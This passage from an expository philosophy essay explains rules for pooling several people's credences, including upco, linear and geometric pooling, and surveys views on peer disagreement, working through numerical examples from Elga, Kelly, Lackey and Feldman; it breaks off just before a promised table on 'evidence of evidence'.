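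Upco can produce what Easwaran and colleagues call synergy, where the new credence lies outside the range of the original ones. In an example they take from Christensen, a doctor is 0.97 confident that he has worked out the right dose of a drug, and an equally qualified colleague independently arrives at 0.96 for the same dose. Averaging the two figures would make him slightly less confident after learning that she agrees with him, whereas Upco raises his credence to 0.999. The doctors are uncertain only because either might have miscalculated, and they are unlikely to have both made the same mistake.

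Synergy doesn't always occur. If one person is at 0.4 and the other at 0.9, upco moves both to 0.86, which is between their starting opinions. With upco, the order in which you meet people doesn't matter. Someone at 0.3 who meets a colleague at 0.5 and another at 0.8 ends up at 0.63 in either order. If she averages instead, she ends up at 0.6 if she meets the colleague at 0.5 first, and at 0.525 if she meets the colleague at 0.8 first.

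As with red and white balls, upco depends only on how many more people are on one side than the other. Suppose jurors judge independently and each is right 80% of the time. Ten unanimous jurors then provide exactly as much evidence as 2,010 jurors who split 1,010 to 1,000. Many people find this surprising, because a unanimous vote sounds much more convincing than a near tie.

Under upco, a report of 0.5 does not change your credence. Easwaran and colleagues call this the break-even point, and they move it when people share background knowledge. Three friends in Southern California, where 80% of days are sunny, wonder whether Saturday will be sunny. If all three say 0.8, none of them has learned anything specific to Saturday, and they should stay at 0.8. Plain upco would raise their credence to 0.98. Setting the break-even point at 0.8, which amounts to dividing by the shared prior, keeps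 them at 0.8.

The result also depends on which claims you apply the rule to. Suppose you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice is sure that it is either 8 or 9 April, with a credence of 0.5 in each. If you apply upco only to the claim that his birthday is 8 April, her 0.5 leaves your credence at 1/365. If you instead multiply your credence by hers for each of the 365 days and rescale the products to sum to 1, you arrive at 0.5 for each of the two dates, as you should.

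### How much evidence each person has

The urn could have only two compositions, so a credence in one of them summed up everything that Ana or Ben had seen. A credence doesn't always sum up a person's evidence. Suppose they toss a coin whose bias, meaning its chance of landing heads, could be anything from 0 to 1, and they start by treating every bias as equally likely. After h heads in n tosses, the right credence that the next toss will land heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

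Ana has seen 3 heads in 4 tosses, so her credence is 4/6, or 0.67. Ben has seen 40 heads in 100 other tosses, so his is 41/102, or 0.40. Together they have seen 43 heads in 104 tosses, which supports 44/106, or 0.415. Although they reason equally well, Ana should change her credence a lot and Ben should barely change his, because he has far more evidence.

You can't tell this from their credences in heads. If Ana had seen 67 heads in 100 tosses and Ben 3 in 8, they would also have reported 0.67 and 0.40, but the combined evidence would support 0.65. So no formula that uses only those two figures can be right in both cases. The midpoint, 0.53, and the upco result, 0.57, are far from the right answer in both.

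Upco fails here because Ana's tosses and Ben's are not independent given how the next toss will land. Both sets depend on the bias, which you can't determine from a single future toss. But if you knew the bias, you would learn nothing more about Ben's results from Ana's. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2024), in *Updating on the evidence of others*, explain that upco does work if the two people instead share their credences about the possible biases.

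If the bias is b, the probability of 3 heads and 1 tail is proportional to b³(1 − b). Since Ana started out treating all biases alike, her credences now follow a curve of that shape. Ben's follow b⁴⁰(1 − b)⁶⁰. Upco multiplies them:

b³(1 − b) × b⁴⁰(1 − b)⁶⁰ = b⁴³(1 − b)⁶¹

Multiplying Ana's and Ben's credences combines their tosses, so the result is the curve for someone who has seen 43 heads and 61 tails. Ana has seen so few tosses that her curve is broad and barely shifts Ben's narrow peak.

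In an example of Pettigrew and Weisberg's, you see 5 heads in 20 tosses of a coin and a friend sees 15 in another 20. If the two of you average your credences about the bias, you get a curve with two humps, one near a quarter and one near three-quarters. Upco gives a single hump centred on a half, which is right for someone who has seen 20 heads in 40 tosses.

The method assumes that your friend started with equal credence in every bias. If she didn't, you can divide by her prior, provided you know it. People sometimes reveal their priors by saying what they used to think. If you don't know her prior, upco still adds her evidence to yours, but it also mixes her prior with yours. Pettigrew and Weisberg point out that you may want this if you value her judgment as well as her evidence.

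Easwaran and colleagues describe a case in which applying upco to the wrong claim gives an impossible answer. Two people know that a coin is either fair or lands heads two-thirds of the time, and each has a credence of 0.6 that the next toss will land heads. Upco raises this to 0.69, but the coin's chance of landing heads is at most two-thirds. They should instead apply upco to the claim that the coin is biased. Each must also have a credence of 0.6 in that claim, and upco raises it to 0.69, which raises their credence in heads to only 0.62.

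Averaging does much better with predictions about the next toss than it did with the urn. If Ana has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses and Ben 4 in another 10, their credences are 0.67 and 0.42. The midpoint is 0.54, and the combined evidence supports 0.55. The midpoint comes close because both people are in effect estimating a frequency from samples of the same size. When the samples differ in size, an average weighted by the number of tosses each person has seen comes close to the right answer.

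### Choosing a pooling rule

A pooling rule is a formula that turns several people's credences into one. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compare three families:

- Linear pooling takes an average of the credences, which may give some people more weight than others.
- Geometric pooling raises each credence to a power, multiplies the results and rescales them. The powers are the people's weights and add up to 1. For two people with equal weight and a yes-or-no question, the combined odds are the square root of the product of their odds.
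- Multiplicative pooling multiplies the credences themselves and a fixed correction for the prior, then rescales. Upco is the version with no correction.

Dietrich and List conclude that geometric pooling suits people who have the same information but interpret it differently, while multiplicative pooling suits people who each have private information. They base this on how the pooled opinion should change when new evidence arrives.

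Suppose Ana and Ben, with credences of 0.80 and 0.33, both see another red ball drawn. It shouldn't matter whether they update on it before or after pooling their opinions. Geometric pooling gives 0.74 either way. Linear pooling gives 0.69 if they update first and 0.72 if they pool first. Upco gives 0.80 if they pool first and 0.89 if they update first, because it then counts the new ball twice.

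Now suppose only Ana sees the extra ball. It shouldn't matter whether she takes it into account before they pool their opinions, or they pool first and then both take it into account. Upco gives 0.80 either way, but geometric pooling gives 0.67 if she updates first and 0.74 if they pool first. Ana's ball should double the combined odds, but if she updates first, geometric pooling gives her opinion half the weight, so the ball multiplies the odds by only 1.41. Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative rules are the only ones that always pass this second test.

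Dietrich's earlier paper opens with a group whose members all think a hypothesis is 70% likely. If they all have the same information, the group has good reason to say 70% too, which is the answer that linear and geometric pooling give. If they have separate evidence, the answer depends on how likely each person thought the hypothesis was before seeing their evidence. Two people who have each risen from 50% to 70% should combine to 84%, and three should combine to 93%. Two people who have each fallen from 90% to 70% should combine to 38%. If they all started at 70%, their evidence has had no net effect, and the answer is still 70%.

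The table applies the rules to the cases above. The last column gives the right answer each time.

| Case | Linear | Geometric | Upco | Multiply odds, divide by shared odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate draws, 0.80 and 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Separate draws, both 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Both 0.5, having started at 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both 0.80, with one red ball in common | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

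Dietrich and List think linear pooling can still be justified as a fair way to represent a group, though not as a way to combine what its members know. For example, a panel may need to issue a figure on behalf of members who keep their own opinions. Linear pooling also makes the group's credence in any event depend only on the members' credences in that event, so a chair can't change the result by adding other questions to the agenda.

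### Pooling credences about every possibility

Baccelli and Stewart (2020), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, show that geometric pooling combines separate evidence perfectly when people share a prior, report their credences in every complete state (every fully specified way things could be), and have evidence that only rules out some of those states.

Pettigrew and Weisberg give an example in *Geometric Pooling*. Someone will toss a coin twice, and you and a friend both think the two tosses are more likely to match than not. You see that the first toss lands heads, and your friend sees that the second lands tails.

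| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prior | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| You, after the first toss | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Your friend, after the second toss | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Linear pooling | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Geometric pooling | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Geometric pooling gives a credence of zero to any state that either person has ruled out, which leaves only heads followed by tails. If several states were left, they would keep their relative probabilities from the prior, since neither person's evidence changed those. Linear pooling gives a credence of a third to each of two states that one of the two people knows to be false.

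Pettigrew and Weisberg doubt that this does much to support geometric pooling. Other rules have the same property, including one that uses the harmonic mean and one that uses only which of the other person's credences are zero. If your friend reports her credences in every state, you can work out what she saw from the zeros, so it would be easier for her to just tell you that the second toss landed tails.

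Geometric pooling does less well with opinions about a coin's bias, because no sequence of tosses rules out any bias between 0 and 1. If you see 70 heads in 100 tosses and a friend sees 30 in another 100, geometric pooling gives the same result as seeing 50 heads in 100. The proportion is right, but the pooled opinion reflects only half as many tosses as the two of you saw.

Multiplicative pooling, or upco, uses all the data but can count some of it twice if the same people pool more than once. Suppose you and a friend each toss the coin once, and one of you gets a head and the other a tail. You pool your opinions by upco, and then each of you tosses a tail. If you use upco again, the result will be as if you had seen 2 heads in 6 tosses instead of 1 in 4, because the first two tosses count twice. Geometric pooling keeps the proportion right however many times you repeat it. You can also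 avoid the problem by treating the result of the first round as your new shared prior and dividing by it in the second.

### When the evidence is not independent

The two tosses also show that multiplying two people's odds and dividing by the prior odds can give the wrong answer when their evidence isn't independent given the claim. Suppose you and your friend are asked only whether the tosses match, and you both start at 2/3. You see heads on the first toss and your friend sees tails on the second, which leaves each of you at 2/3. Combining your odds gives 2/3 again, but the two observations together rule out a match, so the right credence is 0.

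A more common problem is that people's evidence overlaps in ways they don't know about. Doctors, for example, read the same journals and often rely on the same tests. Dietrich and List accept that multiplicative pooling is no longer justified when people's private information is correlated, because the strength of two correlated pieces of evidence is not the product of their separate strengths.

This objection is more serious for large groups. If ten people have each raised their credence from 0.5 to 0.7 on separate evidence, their combined credence should be above 0.999. If all ten are relying on the same report, it should be 0.7. Someone who wrongly assumes that their evidence is independent will be almost certain of a claim that has a 30% chance of being false. Averaging has the opposite fault, since it leaves the group at 0.7 even when all the evidence is separate.

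Easwaran and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, giving less weight to opinions that are partly dependent. If you think that five people's opinions are worth only three independent ones, you can raise each person's odds to the power 3/5 before multiplying. Five people at 0.67 would then combine to 0.89, whereas plain upco would give 0.97. But you have to estimate how dependent the opinions are, and they leave open whether any simple formula can handle dependence in general.

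Even a rough idea of how much the evidence overlaps is useful. Suppose Ana and Ben have each seen one red ball, both have a credence of 0.67 that the urn is mostly red, and they are equally likely to have seen the same ball or separate ones. They should stay at 0.67 if it was the same ball and move to 0.80 if it wasn't. To allow for both possibilities, they can calculate the probability that both would see red. If the urn is mostly red, this is 2/3 for the same ball and 4/9 for separate balls, which averages 5/9. If it is mostly white, the probabilities are 1/3 and 1/9, which average 2/9. The odds that the urn is mostly red are therefore 5 to 2, so their credence should be 0.71.

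If Ben had reported 0.33, Ana would have known that they had looked at different balls. When they agree, she can ask him when he looked at his ball. People can often say where their evidence came from even when they can't easily describe the evidence itself.

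## When both people have the same evidence

Ana could adopt Ben's credence outright because it reflected draws she hadn't seen. If they have watched the same draws and he reports a different credence, she learns only that at least one of them has made a mistake. She can no longer rely on the proof that she should defer to him, because it assumed that he reasons correctly.

In his 2005 paper, Kelly treats another person's belief as a proxy for her evidence. Her belief can stand in for that evidence if you haven't seen it, but once you have, treating her belief as a further reason seems to count the same evidence twice. He gives the example of an insurance company that charges teenagers more because they drive more recklessly on average. If the company knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, it would no longer need to consider his age.

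The comparison works only if you can read the evidence without error. A company that has watched a teenager drive only twice should still consider his age. Similarly, someone who has gone through a file once may have misread it, and another competent person's reading can help her find out.

### Evidence about the claim and evidence about the reasoning

First-order evidence bears directly on the disputed claim, as an opinion poll bears on who will win an election. Higher-order evidence concerns what someone's evidence supports or whether they have reasoned well from it, and it bears on the claim only through those questions. Chen and Worsnip propose roughly this definition in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*. Suppose you are sure that your party will win an election, and a friend shows you that you have often overrated the evidence for results you hoped for. Your record gives you a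 reason to doubt your reading of the polls, though it is not evidence about how anyone will vote.

Chen and Worsnip reject two simpler definitions of higher-order evidence. The first, any evidence about what your evidence supports, is too broad. It would include a new poll, since the poll should make you more confident that your evidence favours the leading party. The second, only evidence with no bearing on the claim itself, is too narrow because it leaves out a case that philosophers want to include. Sherlock Holmes goes over a murder scene with you and tells you that the evidence you have both seen strongly supports the priest's guilt. His remark is about the evidence, but because evidence usually points to the truth, it is also some reason to think the priest did it.

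Higher-order evidence can also come from sources other than another person. In *Conciliation without Command*, Chaturvedi and Kashyap imagine an expert logician, Gargi, who is 0.9 confident that a conclusion follows from its premises. She then learns that she has taken a drug under which she gets such problems right only half the time, however sure she feels. They argue that her credence should fall to 0.5, although the premises have not changed. They argue that it should fall just as far, again with the same premises, if, instead of learning about the drug, she hears that an equally good logician has a credence of 0.1.

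### Splitting the bill

In Christensen's best-known example, two equally reliable friends look at the same restaurant bill and work out what each person owes. One gets $43 and the other $45 (retold in Cocchiaro and Trpin 2025, *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*).

Suppose the two people, Ana and Ben, each get such sums right 90% of the time, make mistakes independently, and get different figures if both are wrong. Before they compare answers, the possibilities are as follows.

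| | Ben is right | Ben is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is right | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Ana is wrong | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The disagreement rules out the case where both are right. The other three cases have a total probability of 0.19, so the chance that Ana is right is 0.09 ÷ 0.19, or about 0.47. Ben's chance is the same, and there is a 0.05 chance that both are wrong. Each of them should lower their confidence from 0.9 to 0.47.

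Now suppose that Ana gets such sums right 99% of the time and Ben still gets 90% right. The chance that she is right and he is wrong is 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.099, and the chance of the reverse is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009. The chance that both are wrong is 0.001. Given that they disagree, she is right with probability about 0.91 and he is right with probability about 0.08. Ben should therefore accept her figure, deferring to her as an analyst expert.

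Ana is better at arithmetic than Ben, but his answer at the restaurant should still lower her credence in her own from 0.99 to 0.91, because he may have caught one of her rare mistakes. Ben, as the database expert, could ignore Ana's opinion completely because he had seen all of her draws.

### Equal weight

Conciliating means moving your credence towards that of the person who disagrees with you. Elga defends a strong form of it, which he calls the equal weight view. On this view, if you counted a friend as a peer in Elga's sense before you disagreed, you should think that each of you is equally likely to be right once you do.

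Elga argues for this by asking what would happen otherwise. Suppose you and your friend judge a long series of claims from the same evidence, and nobody tells you the right answers. Each time you disagree, you are 70% confident that she is wrong. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about 70. If you treated the cases as independent, you would put the chance that she had done as well as you at less than one in 10,000. You would have become almost certain that you were the better judge just by noting that she disagreed with you, which Elga finds absurd. He compares this to checking your colour vision by looking at a series of walls and noting that each one is the colour it looks.

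His full rule also covers people who aren't peers. Your credence that you are right should equal the credence you would have given, before thinking the matter through, to being right in a disagreement under these circumstances. If you know your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and beforehand you would have been 80% confident of being right in a disagreement on a hot day, then you should be 80% confident when one occurs. The rule gives Ana 0.91 and Ben 0.08 when she is the better calculator.

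The phrase "before thinking the matter through" expresses a requirement that Christensen calls Independence. You have to judge how reliable the other person is without using the reasoning she disputes. Otherwise, anyone could dismiss a friend's disagreement by arguing that his own answer is correct and so she must have made a mistake. Gargi would make the same error if she argued that the drug can't have affected her because her proof is valid.

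Independence is also needed for the arithmetic above. The bill entails the correct share, so a perfect reasoner would have a credence of 1 in the right figure whatever her friends thought. Chaturvedi and Kashyap point out that when evidence entails a conclusion, it is hard to see how disagreement could matter unless people set their own reasoning aside. So Ana has to treat her answer as a reading from an instrument that is right nine times in ten.

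### Standing by a correct answer

In 2005, Kelly took the opposite position, now known as the right-reasons view. If you have judged the shared evidence correctly and your peer hasn't, you may keep your opinion, and she should change hers. He grants that the two of you seemed equally good judges before the dispute, but one of you has judged this evidence better, and he sees no reason to ignore that. You can think your peer is wrong this time without thinking she is a worse judge in general, just as one chess player can beat another of equal skill.

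Kelly also argues that the mere existence of a disagreement can't matter much. If a tyrant killed everyone who rejected a view, the arguments for it would be no better than before. He concludes that we should worry instead about the strength of the reasons a dissenter has or could have.

In *More Hope for Conciliationism*, Justin (2025) replies that an actual disagreement carries information that a possible one doesn't. In his example, you and Rory are equally good copy-editors, and you find 76 mistakes in an article while Rory finds 70. Using figures from the philosopher Carey, he supposes that the two of you agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree 10% of the time, with each of you right in half of those cases. Before you hear Rory's total, you have an 85% chance of being right. (Justin gives 80%, which leaves out the disagreements in which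 you are right.) Once you know that you disagree, your chance is 50%. But it was always certain that Rory might disagree, so thinking about that possibility gives you no reason to change your credence.

Kelly later gave up the right-reasons view. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), a shortened version of a 2010 paper, he imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises that the proof is sound. She shows it to one colleague after another, and each independently tells her that it fails. Kelly thinks it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain. If she could reasonably give the first colleague's opinion no weight, she could be just as confident when she met the second, and so on through the whole profession. She is right, but she can't simply see that she is, and her colleagues have given her a reason to doubt it.

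### Counting all the evidence

In that later paper, Kelly defends the total evidence view. After a disagreement, your evidence consists of the original evidence, the fact that you responded to it in one way, and the fact that your peer responded in another, and what you should believe depends on all three. He objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant to what people should believe once they have formed opinions about it.

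Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim. You correctly arrive at 0.2, and your peer mistakenly arrives at 0.8. Kelly accepts that you should become somewhat more confident in the claim when you hear your peer's opinion. But he finds it implausible that you should both move by the same amount and meet at 0.5, when only your peer has misjudged the evidence.

In another of Kelly's examples, which he credits to Aaron Bronfman, two people both misjudge the evidence. It supports a credence of 0.3, but one of them arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they average, both end up at 0.8, and the equal weight view seems to make this reasonable. He doubts that two people can make a badly supported belief reasonable by comparing opinions.

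A defender could reply that averaging is the right response to the disagreement but can't repair earlier mistakes, just as copying a total correctly doesn't fix an error in the addition. Kelly answers that this has an odd result in the case of 0.2 and 0.8. After averaging, both people have the same evidence and the same credence of 0.5, but only one of them would be reasonable. Whether that is unacceptable depends on whether a reasonable opinion only has to fit your current evidence or also has to be reached in the right way.

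Kelly offers no formula for weighing the two kinds of evidence. He thinks the original evidence usually matters a good deal when only two people disagree, and matters less as more peers give independent opinions. If enough peers independently make the same mistake, they can come to believe the conclusion reasonably. But opinions that people took from one another add little evidence. He quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen's observation that Oxford students of his generation mostly accepted a certain distinction about kinds of truth, while Harvard students mostly rejected it, as their teachers did. The opinions of a hundred such students provide little more evidence than those of their teachers.

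The original evidence can also outweigh the two opinions. If Ana works out a share of $43 and Ben says $450, which is more than the whole bill, Kelly thinks Ana can dismiss his answer because the bill itself makes it absurd. Elga reaches the same verdict about shares of $28 and $280 without relying on the bill. His reason is that, before doing the sum, Ana would have expected to be right in any dispute where her friend's answer struck her as insane. That changes if her friend finds her answer equally insane and each has had to back down in about half of such disputes before.

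Kelly also questions the examples that make equal weight look obvious. In one, you and a friend watch a close horse race side by side, and you see Horse A win while your friend sees Horse B win. Nearly everyone agrees that you should both suspend judgement. But you had different visual experiences, so you have different evidence. Your combined evidence supports both horses equally, and any view of disagreement can accept that. The same is true of two equally reliable thermometers that give different readings. These cases therefore don't show that people should split the difference when they have the same evidence. The restaurant bill is a better test, because both friends can read every figure on it.

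Kelly replies to Elga's argument about the 100 disagreements by denying that his own view commits him to favouring himself each time. On his view, how confident you should be depends on the evidence in each dispute, and sometimes that evidence will favour your friend. If you in fact judge most of the disputes better, you may come to think you are the better judge. He gives the example of a fellow student in a seminar whose arguments strike you as weaker each week. You may be right to lose respect for her judgement, but you are wrong to do so if you are too dogmatic to see the merits of what she says.

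Kelly admits that these two situations can feel the same from the inside. This is the main point at issue between him and Elga. Two friends can both apply Elga's rule at the table without knowing who is right. If both try to apply Kelly's, each is likely to conclude that the other should move further. Kelly doesn't think this counts against his view, since we can misjudge any evidence without noticing. But it does make the total evidence view less useful as advice to people in the middle of a disagreement.

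### Justified confidence and self-knowledge

Jennifer Lackey's justificationist view falls between these positions. As Besong explains in *Disagreeing with Confidence*, Lackey thinks that how much a disagreement matters depends on both your justified confidence before it arose and your personal information. Personal information is what you know about your own state but not about the other person's, such as that you aren't exhausted, depressed or on medication. If you have eaten at a restaurant for 15 years and a friend denies that it is where you say, the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with your friend.

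Suppose that one person in a hundred is joking, drunk or ill, that half of such people's answers are wrong, and that you know you aren't one of them. Suppose also that people in a normal state get the location of a familiar restaurant wrong one time in 100,000. If you and a friend disagree about the location, the odds are about 500 to 1 that your friend is the one in error. But if you disagree about a sum that people in a normal state get wrong one time in ten, the same personal information makes hardly any difference, since your answer has a 0.48 probability of being right and your friend's has 0.46. Lackey is therefore right that personal information justifies keeping a belief only when people in a normal state very rarely make mistakes.

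This calculation doesn't violate Independence, because it relies on the general fact that people seldom misplace a restaurant they know well, not on your reasoning about where this one is. Justin objects to a version of Lackey's view in which confidence counts for more than that. In the objection, a pilot calculates that she has enough fuel and is 0.99 sure of it. Her co-pilot points out that they may be short of oxygen at this altitude. People short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get half of such calculations wrong. The pilot's confidence doesn't justify dismissing the warning, since she would feel just as sure if she were short of oxygen.

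Besong objects with a different kind of case. Keith sees someone who looks like his student Tom steal a library book and run off when Keith calls Tom's name. Keith's colleague Terence replies that Tom said he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith was justifiably confident and knows more about his own state of mind than about Terence's, so Lackey's view seems to allow him to stay just as confident. Besong thinks this is plainly too dogmatic.

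Besong is right about Keith, but Keith should change his mind because of Terence's information, since he didn't know about the twin. Lackey counts people as peers even if their evidence is only roughly equal, so her view has to handle such cases and Besong's objection is fair. But the objection doesn't show that she is wrong about people who have exactly the same evidence.

### How much reasoning to set aside

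Independence seems too demanding when the other person denies something obvious. In an example that Justin adapts from Kelly, an editor called Max, who knows about as much history as Rory does, announces that the Black Death never happened. Rory would naturally conclude that he must be wrong because the evidence for the plague is overwhelming, but Independence seems to rule out that reasoning. Christensen replies that she has other grounds for dismissing Max's claim. Hardly anyone makes an honest mistake about this, so Max is probably joking or has lost a bet.

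Justin proposes a narrower version of the principle, which requires you to set aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. Rory and Max are peers on common historical knowledge, so Rory can't use that knowledge to dismiss Max. She can use a long article about the plague that she has just read, but only because Max hasn't read it. Justin acknowledges in a footnote that the difficulty returns if Max has read it too. So when both have the same evidence, the narrower principle offers no new solution, and Rory has to rely on an explanation like Christensen's.

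Justin also distinguishes claims specific to disagreement from the general claim that evidence of your unreliability should affect what you believe. He argues that many objections to conciliating are objections to the general claim, and would apply equally to the case of the pilot short of oxygen. He leaves the general claim open but thinks that if it is true, peers should probably conciliate.

One objection is that conciliating defeats itself. Philosophers who are peers disagree about whether to conciliate, so those who believe in it should apparently stop believing in it. Justin replies that the objection assumes peers must suspend judgement altogether. If they average their credences instead, a philosopher who is 0.9 confident in averaging and meets a peer who is 0.5 confident ends up at 0.7, and can still believe in it. But a peer at 0.1 would bring her down to 0.5, and Justin accepts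 that his reply works only in a limited range of cases.

### Scientists who don't back down

Cocchiaro and Trpin apply the debate to a dispute from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neil Ferguson led the response team at Imperial College London, and Johan Giesecke advised Sweden's public health agency. They disagreed about what share of infected people would die and whether strict measures would make much difference to deaths in the long run. They had more or less the same data, mainly from China and Italy, and neither changed his mind.

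Cocchiaro and Trpin argue that, as individuals, the two should each have moved toward the other's view. Their training and publications gave each of them good reason to regard the other as a peer. Neither could fairly stop doing so just because they disagreed, since by that reasoning a student could dismiss her professors. Ferguson said that most epidemiologists agreed with him, but in April 2020 much of the research was unreviewed, and the colleagues he knew about may not have reached their views independently.

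But stubborn scientists can be good for science. Historical cases and computer models suggest that a field may settle on a false theory if everyone agrees quickly, while holdouts keep the alternatives under consideration. Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that the two pressures conflict and that which matters more depends on the circumstances. Two friends who disagree about whether a distant car was a Jeep or a Land Rover, and won't see it again, should conciliate. Two teams with rival explanations of a rare disease may do better to stick to their views while they collect more data.

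This seems a better argument for continuing the research than for staying confident. A team can work on a hypothesis that it thinks has a 40% chance of being true, although people may find it hard to devote years to an idea they doubt. And once the two teams have collected separate data, they no longer have the same evidence, so each has a new reason to listen to the other. A government that has to choose a policy this week needs to know how confident to be in each figure, and the long-run benefits of stubbornness have no bearing on that.

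### Whether a peer's opinion is also first-order evidence

Chen and Worsnip argue that philosophers have overlooked one way in which a peer's opinion is evidence. They accept that it can be higher-order evidence, which tells you only that your belief may be badly supported. A badly supported belief may still be true, so this is not in itself evidence for the opposite. Yet it seems obvious that a reliable person's disagreement is some evidence that you are wrong. They conclude that a peer's opinion is also first-order evidence, as it would be if you had no view and asked her, or as a reliable instrument's reading would be.

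Chaturvedi and Kashyap illustrate the difference with a multiple-choice problem with the possible answers 23, 25, 28 and 29. You choose 28, and an equally good peer chooses 25. Suppose you are each right 90% of the time and your mistakes are spread evenly over the other three answers. Your credence in 28 should fall from 0.90 to 0.48, and your credence in 25 should rise from 0.03 to 0.48. Your credence in each of the other two answers should fall to about 0.02. If you had learned instead that a drug had reduced you to guessing, your credence in each answer would have become 0.25. Both discoveries give you reason to doubt your reasoning, but only your peer's answer is evidence for 25 in particular.

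Chen and Worsnip think conciliating is easier to defend if the other person's opinion is treated as first-order evidence, because that requires only that the person be generally reliable. Treating the disagreement as higher-order evidence of a mistake requires a peer in the strict sense, and it depends on the controversial assumption that a body of evidence supports only one credence.

They are right that a peer's opinion should move you towards her answer and not just make you less sure of yours. It is less clear that her opinion is first-order evidence when you both have the same evidence. Suppose Ana and Ben both saw three reds and one white, and she has checked with a computer that these draws support 0.80. If Ben says 0.94, she has no reason to become more confident, however reliable he usually is. If he had seen draws that she hadn't, his opinion would matter even though she was sure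 of her calculation. So when they have the same evidence, his opinion is relevant to the urn only as evidence of what the draws support. By Chen and Worsnip's definition, that makes it higher-order evidence, like Holmes's remark about the priest. In most real disagreements, the other person also knows something you don't, and then her opinion is clearly first-order evidence too.

### When agreement should make people more confident

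Learning that someone agrees with you can also matter. Suppose Ana and Ben both get $43. Each is right 90% of the time, and when both are wrong, they get the same figure one time in ten. The chance that both are right is 0.81, and the chance that both make the same mistake is 0.001. Each should therefore become about 0.999 confident in $43, although neither has learned anything new about the bill.

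Geometric and linear pooling don't account for this and leave both people at 0.9. That would be correct if both had certainly read the evidence properly and it left the matter uncertain, as a weather chart might. But with the bill, as with the two doctors who arrived at the same dose, the only doubt is whether somebody has miscalculated, and two people working from the same figures can still do the sum independently.

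Agreement matters less if people tend to make the same mistakes. In the copy-editing example, the two editors agree on a wrong total as often as they disagree. If Rory's total matches yours, the chance you are right rises only from 85% to 89%. If two diners both forget to add the tip every time, their totals will always agree, and a second calculation won't help.

### The two kinds of disagreement compared

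| | Different evidence | Same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when both show everything they have | Each learns new facts. If they share a prior and reason correctly, they end up agreeing | Neither learns new facts, but going over the steps together may reveal a mistake |
| Whose track record matters | Each needs to know that the other reads her own evidence correctly | Each needs to compare the other's record with their own |
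| Whether the joint credence can lie outside the range of the two | Yes, if their separate evidence points the same way | Yes, if they are unsure only because either might have made a mistake. Otherwise no |

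## Evidence that has not been or cannot be shared

People who disagree often can't show each other everything they know. There may be too little time, the evidence may be confidential, or the person who has it may be unable to describe it, as with a hunch. But each can still learn that the other has some evidence, and may wonder whether that alone is a reason to change their mind.

*Reasonable Religious Disagreements*, by Feldman, describes two detectives investigating a crime with two suspects, Lefty and Righty. One detective has evidence against Lefty, the other has evidence against Righty, and each justifiably believes that their own suspect is guilty. Then each learns that their colleague has evidence against the other suspect. If the two cases are equally strong, Feldman says, both detectives should suspend judgement.

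Suppose that exactly one of the two suspects is guilty, that both detectives started at even odds, and that each has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, the first detective's favoring Lefty's guilt and her colleague's favoring the other suspect's. The first detective's credence that Lefty did it is 0.9. If she knows how strong her colleague's evidence is, she should divide her odds of 9 to 1 by 9, which brings her credence back to 0.5, even if she hasn't seen the evidence itself.

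### Is evidence of evidence evidence?

Feldman's principle is that "evidence that there is evidence for P is evidence for P", or "evidence of evidence is evidence" for short. Here, evidence for a claim is anything that raises its probability. Philosophers have struggled to find a version of the principle without exceptions, even though it sounds obviously true.

Fitelson (2011) gives a counterexample in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*. Someone draws a card from a standard pack and shows it to John. You learn only that the card is black.

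| | Before you learn the colour | After you learn it is black |
|---|---|---|
| John knows that the card is the ace of spades | 1 in 52 | 1 in 26 |
| The card is an ace | 1 in 13 | 1 in 13 |

If John knows that the card is the ace of spades, he has conclusive evidence that it is an ace. Learning that the card is black doubles the chance that he has this evidence. But the chance of an ace stays the same, because the two red aces are also ruled out.

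On Feldman's final version of the principle, if you have evidence that someone has evidence for a claim, you have at least some evidence for it too. Comesaña and Tal show in *Evidence of evidence is evidence (trivially)* that this version cannot be false. Suppose you draw a card from a full deck and learn only that it is black. The chance that it is an ace stays at 4/52. But it follows that the card isn't the jack of hearts, and that fact on its own raises the chance of an ace to 4/51. Whatever you know, some consequence of it will support any claim you are unsure of, even if everything you know taken together does not. So this version never gives you a reason to change your opinion.

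Tal and Comesaña, in *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, point out that Fitelson's example concerns one particular piece of evidence. Learning the colour makes it more likely that John has seen the ace of spades, but not that he has seen an ace. The chance that he has seen an ace stays at 1/13 (4/52 before, 2/26 after). When a colleague gives you her opinion, you usually learn that she has some evidence or other, so Fitelson's example is not much like ordinary deference.

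Roche, in *Evidence of evidence is evidence under screening-off*, changes the example so that John sees the card only if it is the ace of spades. Learning that the card is black then doubles the chance that John has conclusive evidence for an ace of any kind, but the chance of an ace is still 1 in 13. Tal and Comesaña reply that the existence of evidence matters, whether or not anybody has it. If researchers announce that they have found excellent evidence and then die before describing it, you still have a reason to believe their conclusion.

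Tal and Comesaña's own version has an exception as well. If you learn that there is evidence that it rained here a million years ago, but that it didn't rain, you can be certain it didn't, even though there is evidence that it did. They therefore add the condition that what you learn, combined with the fact that there is evidence for the claim, must still raise the claim's probability.

### Which versions support deference

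Roche's reply, also titled *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?*, gives a counterexample to the repaired principle. His figures are equivalent to the following record for 540 claims on which John has an opinion.

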